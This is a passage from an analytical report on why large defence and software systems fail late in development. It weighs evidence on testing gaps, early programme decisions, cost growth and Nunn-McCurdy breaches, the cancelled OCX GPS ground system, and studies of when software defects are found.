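A less selective source is the Pentagon's oversight office for operational testing, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). It began counting significant problems in the programmes it oversaw in response to concern in Congress about late discoveries. A problem is significant if it worsens the office's assessment of whether a system works in combat, stays in working order or survives attack. *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E*, part of DOT&E's annual report, gives the counts for fiscal year 2016. DOT&E published a similar breakdown for 2014.

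| Significant problems seen in operational testing | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Already known before the operational test | 42 | 130 |
| New, but discoverable in earlier testing | 16 | 35 |
| New, and not discoverable earlier | 11 | 14 |

The office judged that most of the new problems in both years were escaped faults. One example from 2016 was a helmet display that made CV-22 Osprey pilots less aware of their surroundings in bright sunlight. Developmental testers had tried the display only in limited conditions, and could have found the problem by testing it outdoors on a sunny day. The result was most lopsided in computer security. DOT&E reported in 2013 that operational tests of 33 programmes had revealed more than 400 vulnerabilities, and that developers could have found and corrected about 90 per cent of them earlier.

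Problems that people already knew about are the largest group in each column of the table. The two versions of the Navy's Littoral Combat Ship accounted for 22 of the significant problems in 2016, and only 2 of those were new. Someone had already found the other 20, but nobody had fixed them in time, so a reader who saw only the operational test results might have wrongly blamed them on poor early testing. In other programmes, engineers had designed a fix but not finished installing it, or wrongly believed that they had solved the problem.

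Known problems were sometimes misjudged. In a later version of THAAD, the Missile Defense Agency replaced obsolete parts and concluded that the changes would not affect how the system functioned. A flight test of the full, integrated system showed that the changes made it less suitable for service. The table counts this as a known problem, although the integrated test revealed its importance.

DOT&E's figures have another limitation as evidence for component testing. Developmental testing includes tests of complete systems, so a problem it should have found might not have shown up in a test of a single part. In 2013, for instance, the Navy discovered just before an operational test that its MH-60R helicopter could not apply the torpedo settings the Navy wanted to use. Investigators found gaps in communication between the people who managed torpedoes and those who managed naval aircraft. DOT&E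 listed this among the problems that developmental testing should have caught, but it also appears to have been an interaction fault.

Reviewers may also blame earlier testers for missing faults they could not have found. DOT&E's 2012 list included an air defence system that failed to pass some aircraft tracks to a centre in Washington. But DOT&E itself explained that the developmental testers could not have seen the fault in their laboratory, which could not reproduce the links between air defence sectors. They would have needed a better laboratory or access to the live network. Early tests can also make a system look worse than it is. In the same year, the Gray Eagle drone performed well in its operational test after developmental results had suggested that it would be unreliable.

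Unreliability had been the Pentagon's main worry a few years before. In *Implementing the 2007 Developmental Test & Evaluation Defense Science Board Results*, DiPetto (2008) reports that about half of the programmes that completed their initial operational tests were not rated both effective and suitable. "Suitable" means roughly that the forces can keep the system working. For some types of equipment, as many as 80 per cent failed on suitability.

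The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, looked into the causes in *Developmental Test & Evaluation* (2008). Its main finding was that programmes had largely given up "reliability growth" over the previous 15 years. Engineers doing this work run equipment until something breaks, correct the cause and run it again, tracking whether the time between breakdowns is rising. The board concluded that the most important remedy was to plan and fund reliability growth from the start of each programme.

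This is good evidence that earlier work would have prevented late failures. A pump that wears out after 50 hours in a ship will also wear out on a test bench if someone runs it that long. But the board's remedy also involves planning and budget decisions that managers make before there is anything to test.

### Failures that a small test can reproduce

DOT&E had to judge whether an earlier test would have caught a fault, but software researchers can sometimes write the test and check. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) examined a random sample of 198 severe, user-reported failures in five widely used programs that store or process data on many computers at once. They called 48 of these failures catastrophic because all or most users lost normal access to the system.

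They concluded that unit tests could reproduce 153 of the 198 failures (77 per cent). Three computers were enough to reproduce 98 per cent of the failures, although companies run these programs on very large numbers of computers.

These figures are weak evidence that programmers neglected simple component tests, because Yuan and colleagues knew what had gone wrong before they considered how to reproduce it, unlike the programmers who wrote the original tests. Of the failures, 77 per cent (by coincidence the same figure) required more than one event, such as a lost connection followed by a write to a file, and the order of events mattered in 88 per cent of those. The researchers named eight kinds of event, so a sequence of three can take 512 forms, even before a tester decides which file, computer or setting each event should affect. The projects already used unit tests and deliberately injected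 errors, but neither method had caught these failures.

The term "unit test" is also misleading here. Yuan and colleagues' printed example reproduces a loss of data in the database program HBase. It starts three processes that act as three computers, simulates a failed connection between them, and then writes data at the moment that triggers the loss. Programmers can run it with unit-testing tools, but it is a small integration test. Only 37 per cent of the failures could occur on a single computer. Although the 77 per cent figure is good evidence that a test can be small and need few resources, it is poor evidence that testing the parts alone would have been enough.

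The findings about catastrophic failures are much harder to attribute to hindsight. In 92 per cent of them, the software had detected a manageable error and then handled it badly. In 35 per cent, the error-handling code only recorded the error, shut everything down in response to too broad a class of errors, or contained a note from the programmer to finish it later. One unfinished piece of code left jobs hanging on a cluster of 4,000 computers. In another 23 per cent, any test that ran the faulty lines would have exposed the mistake.

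A tester can catch those faults by following a general rule, such as running every piece of error-handling code at least once, without having to imagine a strange sequence of events. Yuan and colleagues admit that running all of this code can be difficult. They also wrote a program called Aspirator to search for the embarrassing mistakes, and ran it on nine systems. It found 121 new bugs and 379 examples of bad practice, and developers had confirmed or fixed 143 of these 500 by publication.

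Some of the weapon failures also look like faults that earlier tests could have caught. The THAAD team could have put the seeker through its normal qualification tests without foreseeing contamination, and the SLAM-ER team could have based a list of tests on complaints about the previous missile.

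## The view that early decisions cause the trouble, and the record of cost growth

A proper ground test would probably have exposed the contamination in THAAD's seeker, but no test could have made the Army's five-year schedule for the missile realistic. People who blame early decisions for late failures think that promises like this cause most of the harm. In their view, a programme is already in trouble if it starts with requirements nobody can meet, a budget that is too low or technology that does not yet work. Managers can often hide the problem until integration, because a simulated part can perform as planned even if the real one doesn't.

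### Programmes that start badly

GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), prepared for a House subcommittee, is the fullest recent statement of this view. It argues that many weapon programmes lack a sound "business case", meaning a workable balance between what the military needs and the technology, design knowledge, money and time available to build it.

The Pentagon has to secure funding for many years ahead before it fully understands what a programme involves. Officials also have a reason to award large contracts quickly, because another programme may get the money if they don't. Programmes then pass their early reviews based on paperwork and optimistic assumptions. As engineers learn more, the estimates of cost and time rise, and managers come under pressure to control them. They buy fewer units, drop some of the promised features or accept deficient equipment years late.

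A programme can go through all of this without a bad test or a hidden mismatch between parts. The US Navy, for example, planned to buy 20 Constellation-class frigates. It took up contract options worth more than $3.4 billion to build six of them before it had completed the basic and functional design. In November 2025, after years of slow progress and uncertain costs, it ended work on four of the six, before there was a finished ship to test. The other two are still under construction, and the Navy is reviewing what use they will be.

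The Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System is a less clear example. The programme was supposed to give soldiers augmented-reality headgear for close combat, and it produced nearly 10,000 units of the first two versions. They did not meet soldiers' needs, so the Army is putting them into storage. GAO presents this as the result of a badly structured programme, but it could equally be a case of late discovery. If trials of a few dozen prototypes would have revealed the same problems, the Army could have avoided building most of the headsets by testing earlier.

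### Starting with immature technology

Engineers rate a technology's maturity on a scale of nine *technology readiness levels*. GAO considers a technology mature enough for product development at level 7. For satellites it accepts level 6, because equipment is difficult to demonstrate in space beforehand.

The Pentagon's "middle tier" of rapid programmes are supposed to produce a prototype or equip troops within five years, which leaves little time to develop immature technology. Yet 18 of the 40 programmes that entered the tier between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology, some of it only at technology readiness level 3 or 4, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). GAO reviewed eight programmes still in the tier and found that seven need further development before they can provide anything usable. "This is why we are not seeing capabilities fielded any faster,"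 GAO's Shelby Oakley said, according to Military Times.

Eleven other programmes that started after 2018 had not identified any of their critical technologies. The Army's XM30 infantry fighting vehicle programme took seven years to identify its own, and several turned out to be immature.

GAO contrasts these programmes with the F-15EX fighter, which entered the rapid tier with its critical technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. This comparison favours the early-decisions view. However, the F-15EX is a new version of an aircraft in service since the 1970s, so it would probably have been easier to finish than a new hypersonic missile even if both had started at the same readiness level.

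Mature technology does not remove integration risk either. The Space Force has identified five critical technologies for Protected Tactical SATCOM-Global, a planned group of communications satellites, and all five have already worked on other satellites. GAO still reports some risk in integrating them with each other and with the new satellite, and possible problems with the interface to the ground control system. Supporters of the interaction view would expect this, since a part that works well on one satellite is designed around assumptions about that satellite.

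The readiness scale also makes it hard to separate early decisions from early tests. A technology reaches level 7 when engineers demonstrate it, so a manager who starts a programme with technology at level 4 has also postponed a component test. People who blame missing tests and people who blame early decisions would both criticise that manager, but the first group would want more testing and the second would want the programme to start later. GAO recommended in 2026 that rapid programmes begin only with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

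### How far back to look for a cause

A critic could say that the early-decisions view is too easy to confirm, because almost any fault can be traced to some decision. The Ariane 5 partners decided to leave the rocket's trajectory out of a specification, and THAAD's managers decided to cut ground tests. If both count as "early decisions", the view fits every failure and so has no predictive value.

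To avoid this, the view's supporters have to make a narrower claim, such as that programmes with realistic budgets, achievable requirements and mature technology have few serious problems late in development, even if they test no more thoroughly than others. Checking this would require studying programmes that went well in addition to those that went wrong.

The claim that early decisions settle the outcome before any test is also too strong. GAO found that leading companies reconsider a product's business case at least every six months and hold back their largest investments until they have validated a basic version of the design. A bad assumption at such a company may waste six months' work. In a weapon programme that fixes its requirements years in advance, the same assumption can go uncorrected for a decade. The decision is equally bad in both cases, but the company discovers the mistake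 in time to change its plans.

### What studies of cost growth found

Records of cost growth cover many more programmes than the famous cases do, so they offer a way to test the view. They need careful reading, because cost growth is a comparison with an estimate. In RAND's *Is Weapon System Cost Growth Increasing?*, researchers at the US policy institute RAND define it as a ratio:

$$\text{cost growth} = \frac{\text{cost estimate in the programme's final report}}{\text{baseline estimate at an earlier milestone}}$$

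Over about 30 years, completed weapon programmes cost on average 46 per cent more than estimated when the Pentagon approved their development (a ratio of 1.46), according to a RAND brief that DefenceTalk republished. The researchers found no clear trend over time.

RAND's *Sources of Weapon System Cost Growth* (2008) used the Pentagon's regular reports to Congress to study 35 mature programmes. It sorted the causes of their cost growth into errors in estimation and scheduling, government decisions, financial matters, and miscellaneous causes. Decisions accounted for more than two-thirds of the growth. Most of these decisions changed the number of units, the requirements or the schedule.

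The other three groups, including estimating errors, therefore shared less than a third of the growth. The study supports blaming officials more than it supports blaming their first decisions, because most of the decisions RAND counted were not early in the relevant sense. A change in quantity or requirements adds to growth only if the government makes it after setting the baseline. A navy that orders two more ships in year 10 increases its bill, but its original plans may have been sensible.

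RAND's result is also a simple average, so a small programme counts as much as a huge one. If the largest overruns had different causes from the typical ones, the explanation that fits most programmes might not account for most of the extra money.

RAND sorted cost changes by reason rather than by stage of work, so the lack of an "integration" group doesn't mean that integration cost little. Suppose two subsystems fail to work together and the engineers need another year. An analyst might record the extra cost as a scheduling error, because the original schedule was too short, or as a decision, because the government approved a new one. Neither entry would identify the mismatch, so we can't use the four groups to measure how much integration faults cost.

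### Unrealistic baselines

The economist David McNicol gives the early-decisions view more direct support in *Root Causes of Cost Growth in Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2020), written for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which does research for the Pentagon. He attributes a large part of the cost growth between 1965 and 2009 to unrealistic features of programmes' initial baselines. He calls the unrealistic baselines the "proximate cause" and then asks what leads programmes to adopt them.

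This seems to conflict with RAND's finding that errors in estimation and scheduling, together with financial and miscellaneous causes, made up less than a third of cost growth. The two studies cover different programmes, which may partly explain the difference. They may also stop at different points in the same chain of events. If a programme starts with too little money, the government may later delay it or buy fewer units, and researchers could attribute the cost growth either to that decision or to the unrealistic baseline that led to it.

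Cost growth is defined relative to a baseline estimate, which also favours McNicol's explanation. If an aircraft will cost $100 million to build however well its engineers work, a baseline of $70 million will result in recorded growth of 43 per cent. With a realistic baseline of $100 million, the same aircraft with the same faults would show no growth. Unrealistic baselines can therefore cause a great deal of cost growth without causing any technical failures, so evidence about them is only indirect evidence about why systems fail late.

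Tate, an IDA analyst, describes an IDA paper which found that acquisition reforms after 1969 made no significant difference to cost growth, though he considers that conclusion incomplete. The finding is consistent with the idea that the incentives to promise too much have persisted through each change in the rules. It is also consistent with several other explanations, such as that weapons became harder to integrate as quickly as managers became better at their jobs.

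A good theory would also have to explain the programmes that stay within budget. *Can We Explain Cost Growth in Major Defense Acquisition Programs?* examines 123 programmes whose cost growth ranged from below zero to more than 100 per cent, and asks whether the acquisition community has an adequate theory of that range. It is easier to explain afterwards why a $10 billion overrun was inevitable than to predict which of two equally ambitious programmes will have one.

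### When a programme exceeds its legal limit

Under a 1982 law known as Nunn-McCurdy, the Pentagon has to report programmes whose cost per unit has risen too far. The law uses two measures of unit cost, which Blickstein and Shelton (2014), in *Digging Out the Root Causes of Nunn-McCurdy Breaches*, give as formulas:

$$\text{acquisition unit cost} = \frac{\text{development funding} + \text{procurement funding}}{\text{units procured}}$$

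$$\text{procurement unit cost} = \frac{\text{procurement funding}}{\text{units procured}}$$

A breach is "significant" if either measure rises by 15 per cent over the current baseline or 30 per cent over the original one, and "critical" if it rises by 25 per cent over the current baseline or 50 per cent over the original. After a critical breach, the programme must by law end unless the Secretary of Defense certifies, among other things, that it is essential.

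These measures can rise while the total cost falls. For example, the Air Force might plan to buy 100 aircraft and then decide it needs only 50.

| | Original plan | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 100 | 50 |
| Development funding | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Procurement funding | $30 billion | $17 billion |
| Total | $40 billion | $27 billion |
| Acquisition unit cost | $400 million | $540 million |
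| Procurement unit cost | $300 million | $340 million |

The Air Force spends $13 billion less than it had planned, but the cost of development is now spread over fewer aircraft. The acquisition unit cost therefore rises by 35 per cent, and the programme has a critical breach even though the aircraft may work perfectly.

The Pentagon reviews the root causes of critical breaches, partly because a breach's size is a poor guide to its cause. GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011) counted 74 breaches in 47 programmes since 1997, with more in 2001, 2005, 2006 and 2009 than in other years. Such a list helps identify troubled programmes, but it includes some that shrank for reasons unrelated to engineering and omits systems that work badly at the planned price.

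### What the Pentagon's totals can show

The most widely quoted figures on cost growth are totals for all of the Pentagon's major programmes. In 2008, GAO put their growth since the first estimates at $295 billion, according to Sullivan's *Defense Acquisitions* (2009), a statement to a Senate committee. A 2009 GAO statement with the same main title updated the figure to $296 billion, a decrease after inflation. Berteau (2011), who examined the causes of overruns and delays in 92 programmes, used GAO's data to report a total of $402 billion across 98 programmes for fiscal year 2010.

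These totals accumulate over the whole life of each programme, whereas GAO's recent headline figures cover a single year. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) found that the estimates for 30 programmes had risen by $49.3 billion since the previous edition. The gap between that figure and $402 billion does not show that the Pentagon has brought its costs under control.

In July 2026, GAO reported that 46 of 72 major programmes had increased in cost by a total of $122 billion, 16 had decreased by $47 billion and 10 had not changed. The net increase was about $75 billion. GAO also reported a rise of $51.8 billion for the programmes it had assessed the year before, but did not explain how the two figures are related, so neither can safely be treated as a precise measure of cost growth over the year.

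A few very large programmes can dominate such totals. The Air Force's Sentinel nuclear missile accounted for 73 per cent of the $49.3 billion increase in 2025. Leonard and Wallace (2014), at RAND, reported a similar concentration in *Air Force Major Defense Acquisition Program Cost Growth Is Driven by Three Space Programs and the F-35A*.

Sentinel is one of the better cases for the early-decisions view. Development began in 2020, and the Air Force reported a critical cost breach in January 2024, when the estimated cost was far above the initial estimate. GAO later put the increase at nearly $35 billion, for a total of more than $129 billion. Four years is early for a system of this size, so the increase, whatever its cause, came before the tests at the end of the programme.

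But a programme's cost can also rise because the military wants more units. Among 32 programmes that GAO examined more closely in 2026, the Ford-class aircraft carrier and the Columbia-class submarine contributed most to the increase. The carrier programme's cost rose because the Navy planned to buy more ships, while the submarine's costs had risen. A decrease can be misleading too. The cost of the Army's M-10 Booker combat vehicle programme fell by 62 per cent because the Army cancelled it.

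### Twelve years to deliver, not twelve years late

GAO also reported in 2026 that major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability. GAO counts from the start of the programme, so the figure includes planned time as well as any delay.

The 12-year figure in GAO's report seems to be partly a forecast. The 43 programmes that had already delivered took an average of 132 months, or 11 years. Another 17 that had not delivered expected to take 149 months, a little over 12 years. The remaining 15 had no date to report or kept it secret. GAO thinks the average will rise, because six programmes have yet to set new dates and others have kept dates that look too optimistic. GAO used the 12-year average again in December 2026 to introduce *Weapon Systems Acquisition: Military Services' Requirements and Portfolio Management Reforms Risk Missing Goals*.

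Long programmes give early mistakes more time to do damage. If engineers first join the main parts in year 9, they are testing them against requirements that may be about nine years old. Even if every part meets its specification, the threat or the available technology may have changed. But a long programme did not necessarily start badly. It may have taken 12 years because its engineers spent five of them correcting faults at integration.

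### When the money appears in the accounts

A programme's accounts record when it spends money, which may be years after the mistake that made the spending necessary. Suppose that in year 2 the designers of a fighter choose a cooling system that is too small. In year 4, engineers could discover this by running all the electronics together on a bench, but nobody does. Pilots notice the overheating in year 9, after the factory has delivered 60 aircraft. If each refit costs $5 million, the programme must spend $300 million, which the accounts show as cost growth during production.

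The expense counts as a production cost only because the Air Force bought aircraft before finding the fault, so an analyst who looked only at those accounts might conclude that neither design nor integration had been much of a problem. Programmes that overlap testing and production run this risk. Military Times, citing GAO's report, noted that the Air Force plans to begin producing a new radar for its B-52 bombers with very little of the flight testing complete. If the remaining flights reveal a serious fault, the Air Force may have to correct radars it has already bought.

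Costs can grow in production for reasons unrelated to earlier mistakes, such as inflation, larger orders or a supplier's bankruptcy. To decide how much of the growth came from earlier mistakes, someone would have to trace individual expenses back to their causes, because the phase in which an expense appears doesn't show what caused it. However, according to the brief on DefenceTalk, RAND's researchers considered cost growth during development a good indicator of a programme's total cost growth. This suggests that trouble in production often begins earlier, though a large and difficult programme could also have separate problems in both phases.

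Official schedules can hide problems in much the same way. Two of the programmes in GAO's 2026 assessment had officially postponed their first operational capability by more than a year. Eight more had postponed events required earlier, such as operational testing or a production decision, without moving the final date by a similar amount. The Columbia submarine programme reported a six-month delay in its operational date, although it estimated that the first boat was at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery. If such a programme announces a long delay after a poor final test, the test will seem to have caused a delay that managers had known about for years.

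A programme can also use up its spare time before integration begins. The Space Force is building two missile-warning satellites called Next Gen OPIR GEO. The subcontractor for their main instrument reported an overrun of about $340 million, which it blamed on complex software and engineering problems. Tests of the flight software found many anomalies and caused delays, and neither launch has any slack left in its schedule. GAO therefore expects that any delay in integration will probably delay a launch and raise costs. A minor wiring problem that a spare fortnight could once have absorbed would now look like an expensive integration failure. However, the first satellite's latest postponement, of seven months, was due to a crowded launch calendar.

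### OCX, a system that passed at the factory

The Next Generation Operational Control System (OCX) was supposed to run the satellites of the Global Positioning System (GPS) from the ground. Raytheon, part of the defence company RTX, developed the system, which is mainly software, for the US Space Force. It had to control the newest satellites and support their more secure military signal, M-code. An early portion for launching and checking the newest satellites arrived in 2017, but the main portion took much longer. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Cancels $6B GPS Ground System Contract* (2026), the programme was 10 years behind schedule, and its estimated cost had risen from $3.7 billion to $6.27 billion.

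GAO warned in 2019 that the OCX programme was not incorporating user feedback and that its list of unresolved issues was growing. Its 2026 assessment described OCX as only partly iterative, because Raytheon was still working towards fixed requirements. GAO wanted the Space Force to identify a smaller set of essential functions and deliver those first. Programme officials replied that this would mean going backwards at such a late stage.

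The Space Force accepted the main portion of OCX from Raytheon in July 2025, after several years of factory testing, according to Inside GNSS's *Space Force Terminates GPS Next Generation Ground Control Program After $6.27 Billion* (2026). Officials told GAO the programme had processed multiple waivers and deviations to allow the delivery. Pentagon testing officials said OCX met its main performance requirements except one for keeping GPS time accurate. Satellite clocks drift, and the system could not yet correct them as required. The Space Force planned to let the old control system handle the clocks during the coming tests.

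Government testers then connected OCX to the rest of GPS, including satellites, ground equipment and receivers. Bloomberg Government's *More Problems Found in RTX's GPS Satellite Control System* (2026) reported in March that they found "extensive system issues across all sub-systems". The testers also tried previously untested functions, such as moving satellites in orbit and scheduling. The growing list of defects included problems in handling M-code, managing the satellites and keeping out attackers. Colonel Stephen Hobbs, whose unit operates GPS, said in a statement quoted by Via Satellite (2026) that the problems "would put current GPS military and civilian capabilities at risk".

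Between September and November 2025, the Space Force compared the work needed to finish OCX with the work needed to upgrade the existing system. It judged the OCX schedule much riskier. The Air Force's acquisition executive recommended cancellation late that year, and the Pentagon terminated the programme on 17 April 2026. According to Breaking Defense's *Space Force kills OCX GPS ground control system citing insurmountable challenges* (2026), the official reason was that OCX could not deliver what GPS needed in time and at an acceptable risk. In a statement that appears in Space4Peace's *Pentagon pulls the plug on one of the military's most troubled space programs*, RTX responded that Raytheon had delivered the system in 2025 and had continued to support the Space Force since.

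The Space Force will continue to upgrade the older system, which dates from 2007. Lockheed Martin received a $105 million contract for that work (Defense Daily, *Pentagon To Move Forward On AEP Upgrades For GPS*, 2026). The next long-term contract to maintain and upgrade the ground system is not due until mid-2028 (DefenseScoop, *Space Systems Command eyes mid-2028 for GPS sustainment upgrade contract*, 2026). The military cannot fully use some of the most advanced features of satellites already in orbit.

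The Space Force's figure of $6.27 billion covers Raytheon's funding and the government's testing and support. GAO says the programme spent more than $7 billion. Inflation may explain part of the difference, since GAO converts costs to 2025 dollars in its annual assessment.

All three explanations for late failure fit part of the OCX case. OCX passed years of factory tests and then did badly when testers joined it to the rest of GPS, as supporters of the interaction view would predict. But the testers reported trouble in every subsystem, and some defects surfaced only then because nobody had tried the relevant functions before. A demanding factory test of orbital manoeuvres with simulated satellites might have found some of them. GAO does not say how many of the defects could be found only with real satellites.

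The early-decisions view best explains the years before July 2025. By then the programme was already years late and had spent most of its money, so the government's integrated tests could not have caused most of the overrun. Tom Ainsworth, the acting acquisition executive who recommended the termination, criticised "all or nothing" deliveries and called for smaller, faster ones. Programme officials also blamed technical challenges, poor systems engineering and Raytheon's performance, which were not just the result of Pentagon decisions at the start. A smaller first version might have reached the same integrated tests years earlier and failed them too, but the Space Force would have had more time and money to fix it.

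OCX will appear in the cost records as a programme that grew by about 69 per cent, from $3.7 billion to $6.27 billion. Other programmes have grown by more and still produced something useful. The Space Force did not get a working replacement for its control system, a loss that cost growth does not measure.

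## At which stage defects are found, and what late discovery costs

OCX's accounts show what the programme cost, but not how many of its defects engineers could have found before the government's tests. Software researchers have studied this kind of question by counting defects and recording when each one began and when it was found. The most quoted figures come from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Feiler and colleagues wrote for the SEI in 2013 that 70 per cent of defects begin in the requirements or the architecture, split equally between the two, and that engineers find 80 per cent of all defects at system integration or later.

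These numbers concern safety-critical software, such as the programs that control aircraft. They are harder to interpret than they look, although they seem to show clearly that complex systems fail mainly at late integration.

### Eighty per cent of what?

The paper's opening paragraph applies the 80 per cent figure to defects that begin in requirements and architecture, but a later page applies it to all errors. In a project with 100 defects, 70 of them from requirements and architecture, 80 per cent would be 56 defects on the first reading and 80 on the second.

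| | If 80% refers to requirements and architecture defects | If 80% refers to all defects |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and architecture defects found late | 56 of 70 | 50 to 70 of 70 |
| Other defects found late | 0 to 30 of 30 | 10 to 30 of 30 |
| Total found late | 56 to 86 | 80 |
| Total found before integration | 14 to 44 | 20 |

Both versions of the claim can be true of the same project if engineers also find 24 of the other 30 defects late. But those 30 are mostly coding mistakes, which component tests are good at catching, so it would be surprising if four-fifths of them got through. If component tests caught all 30, engineers would find 44 of the 100 defects before integration, more than twice the 20 implied by the "all errors" version.

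A third form of the claim, in the slides *Architecture-Centric Virtual Integration Practice with AADL* (Feiler, 2018), is that engineers discover 80 per cent of issues after unit testing. This claim is looser because it counts a fault as late even if a supplier finds it while joining two of its own small pieces of software.

The slides also put rework after unit testing at about half the cost of developing a whole system. Software accounted for 66 per cent of total development cost in 2010, and Feiler projected 88 per cent for 2024. If these numbers are right, well over half of software spending goes on rework after unit tests. *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Boehm and Basili, 2001) estimates that projects spend 40 to 50 per cent of their effort on avoidable rework across all stages. The SEI's estimate is very high by comparison, though the two don't strictly conflict, because aircraft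 software may well be worse than average and some rework is unavoidable.

The basis for the 70 and 80 per cent figures is also unclear. Feiler and colleagues cite a 2010 paper on an aircraft industry initiative and four older works: Barry Boehm's 1981 textbook *Software Engineering Economics*, a 2002 study by the US standards agency NIST, and works by Dabney (2003) and Galin (2004). They don't say which of the four works supports which number, give a sample size, or separate measurements from estimates. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) confirmed that Boehm's book draws on real projects, but the data they traced concern the cost of repairs. It seems safest to treat the SEI's numbers as an informed generalisation. The SEI was also recommending ways to check a design before anyone builds it, and a high rate of late discovery strengthens the case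 for them.

The 80 per cent figure is also hard to reconcile with studies of peer review, in which colleagues read a design or code to look for mistakes. Boehm and Basili report studies in which reviews caught between 31 and 93 per cent of defects, with a median of about 60 per cent. If a project's reviews catch 60 out of 100 defects, at most 40 are left for integration. The SEI's figure could describe a project that reviews its work badly or doesn't record what its reviewers find.

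Even if the figures are accurate, they only show where faults begin and where engineers find them, not when engineers could first have found them. A mistake in the architecture might only be visible once the system is assembled, or one person might have noticed it earlier by reading two documents.

Tests of single parts may miss so many requirements errors because many of these errors are omissions, which tests against a specification usually don't catch. Feiler and colleagues cite a NASA study in which 33 per cent of requirements errors were missing requirements and another 21 per cent were incomplete ones. Tests of the Mars Polar Lander's touchdown software missed an omission of this kind.

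### What counts as an interface fault

Counts from particular projects have clearer origins. In *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System* (1992), Perry and Stieg studied one release of an AT&T system that had at least a million lines of code and ran on many machines in several places. The release added or changed about 15 to 20 per cent of the code. They sent a questionnaire to the people responsible for each problem report and got back about 68 per cent of the questionnaires.

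More than half of the reports had nothing to do with faults in the release. About a quarter concerned the tests or the test laboratory, 14 per cent repeated earlier reports, and 16 per cent came from user misunderstandings. Only 34 per cent concerned requirements, design or coding faults, so the raw number of reports greatly overstates how many faults reached testing.

Perry and Stieg looked more closely at the design and coding faults and classed 49 per cent of them as interface faults, meaning faults associated with structures that a module (a separate piece of the program) used but that were outside it. This category is broader than interaction faults. For example, a programmer who misreads clear instructions and calls another team's function incorrectly creates an interface fault, even though the error is in the programmer's own module. Testing that module with an accurate stand-in for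 the function could catch the fault.

The 49 per cent also depends on how Perry and Stieg sorted their 22 types of fault. They counted 6 types as implementation faults, meaning faults inside a module, and the other 16 as interface faults. Those 16 include mistakes in error handling, memory use and data structure design, which can also occur inside one module. Four types most plainly concern connections between parts: badly structured interfaces, unexpected dependencies, unknown interactions and broken communication rules. Together these account for only about 20 per cent of the design and coding faults. Perry and Stieg called their division rough and noted that some implementation faults may also have involved interfaces.

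They also reported the results of two earlier studies that used the same definition. Victor Basili and Barry Perricone had studied a medium-sized system in 1984, and Perry and Michael Evangelist had studied a large real-time system.

| Study | System | Stage covered | Interface faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basili and Perricone | Medium-sized | Development | 39% of faults, the largest class |
| Perry and Evangelist | Large, real-time | Development and later changes | 68% of all faults |
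| Perry and Stieg | One release of a very large real-time system | Testing onwards | 49% of design and coding faults |

The two large systems have a higher share of interface faults, as supporters of the interaction view would expect. But three studies that cover different stages and calculate their percentages from different totals can't establish a trend. For example, the 49 per cent figure excludes requirements faults, while the 68 per cent figure is a share of all faults.

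Interface faults at AT&T were no harder to find than other faults, but they took more work to fix. They accounted for 49 per cent of the design and coding faults but about 56 per cent of the repair effort.

The questionnaire also asked about underlying causes, and the answers give some support to each explanation of late failure. About 80 per cent of the faults that respondents blamed on incomplete or missing requirements were interface faults. So were 63 per cent of those that programmers had submitted "under duress", meaning that they knew the work was wrong but usually had a deadline to meet. Respondents chose walk-throughs, in which developers talk through how the parts of a program interact, as the best way to have prevented 25 per cent of the faults, and better test planning for only 10 per cent. Respondents gave these opinions as long as nine months after fixing the faults, and managers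 did not allow Perry and Stieg to check them.

### Faults that nobody writes down

AT&T's engineers began logging faults only when formal testing started. They fixed earlier faults informally, as most programmers do when they notice a mistake in code they have just written.

Leaving early fixes unlogged can greatly distort a count of faults. Suppose a system has 100 faults, of which 70 lie within single components and 30 lie between components. Developers fix 50 of the 70 at their desks and log none of them. Logging starts at integration, so the log contains the remaining 20 component faults and all 30 interface faults. A researcher who reads it will report that 60 per cent of the faults were interface faults and that engineers found all the faults at integration or later. In fact, 30 per cent were interface faults, and developers had fixed half of all the faults before integration began.

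Perry and Stieg were aware of the problem and recommended that AT&T collect data on faults throughout development. They also noticed that system testing, which found the most faults, was where people looked hardest. A project that put most of its testing effort into component testing would probably find more of its faults at that stage.

Some projects do keep early records, and their results look very different. Menzies and colleagues used data from teams that followed the SEI's Team Software Process (TSP), in which developers time their work and log every defect that escapes the stage where it began. These teams removed 44 per cent of their defects before coding. Menzies and colleagues also mention NASA robotics projects that removed 58 per cent before coding.

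TSP data are open to the opposite objection. A spelling mistake counts as a defect if someone catches it in a review, and about a quarter of the repairs were simple changes to documentation. Logging such small errors raises the share of defects that teams find early, just as ignoring them at AT&T raised the share found late. TSP also defines interface defects differently. It includes the format of what users see, so a badly laid-out screen could count as one even if the parts of the program all worked well together.

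Defect counts also give a spelling mistake the same weight as a fatal flaw. Boehm and Basili cite an analysis of nine large IBM products in which about 0.3 per cent of the defects caused about 90 per cent of the downtime.

### The hundredfold rule

Many engineers accept that late discovery is common and argue mainly about what it costs. In 2001, Boehm and Basili wrote that finding and fixing a software problem after delivery is "often 100 times more expensive" than doing so during requirements and design. They had added "often" to an earlier version of the rule, explaining that the ratio is closer to 5 to 1 for small, non-critical systems and that a good architecture can reduce it considerably even for large, critical ones. Feiler and colleagues put the cost of late repairs in safety-critical systems as high as 300 to 1,000 times what it would have been in the stage where the defect began.

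McConnell (2001) pointed out in *An Ounce of Prevention* that changing one sentence of a requirements document can mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of user documentation. Correcting the sentence before that work exists avoids having to redo it. This explains why corrections cost more the later an error is found, but not why the cost should rise a hundredfold rather than threefold.

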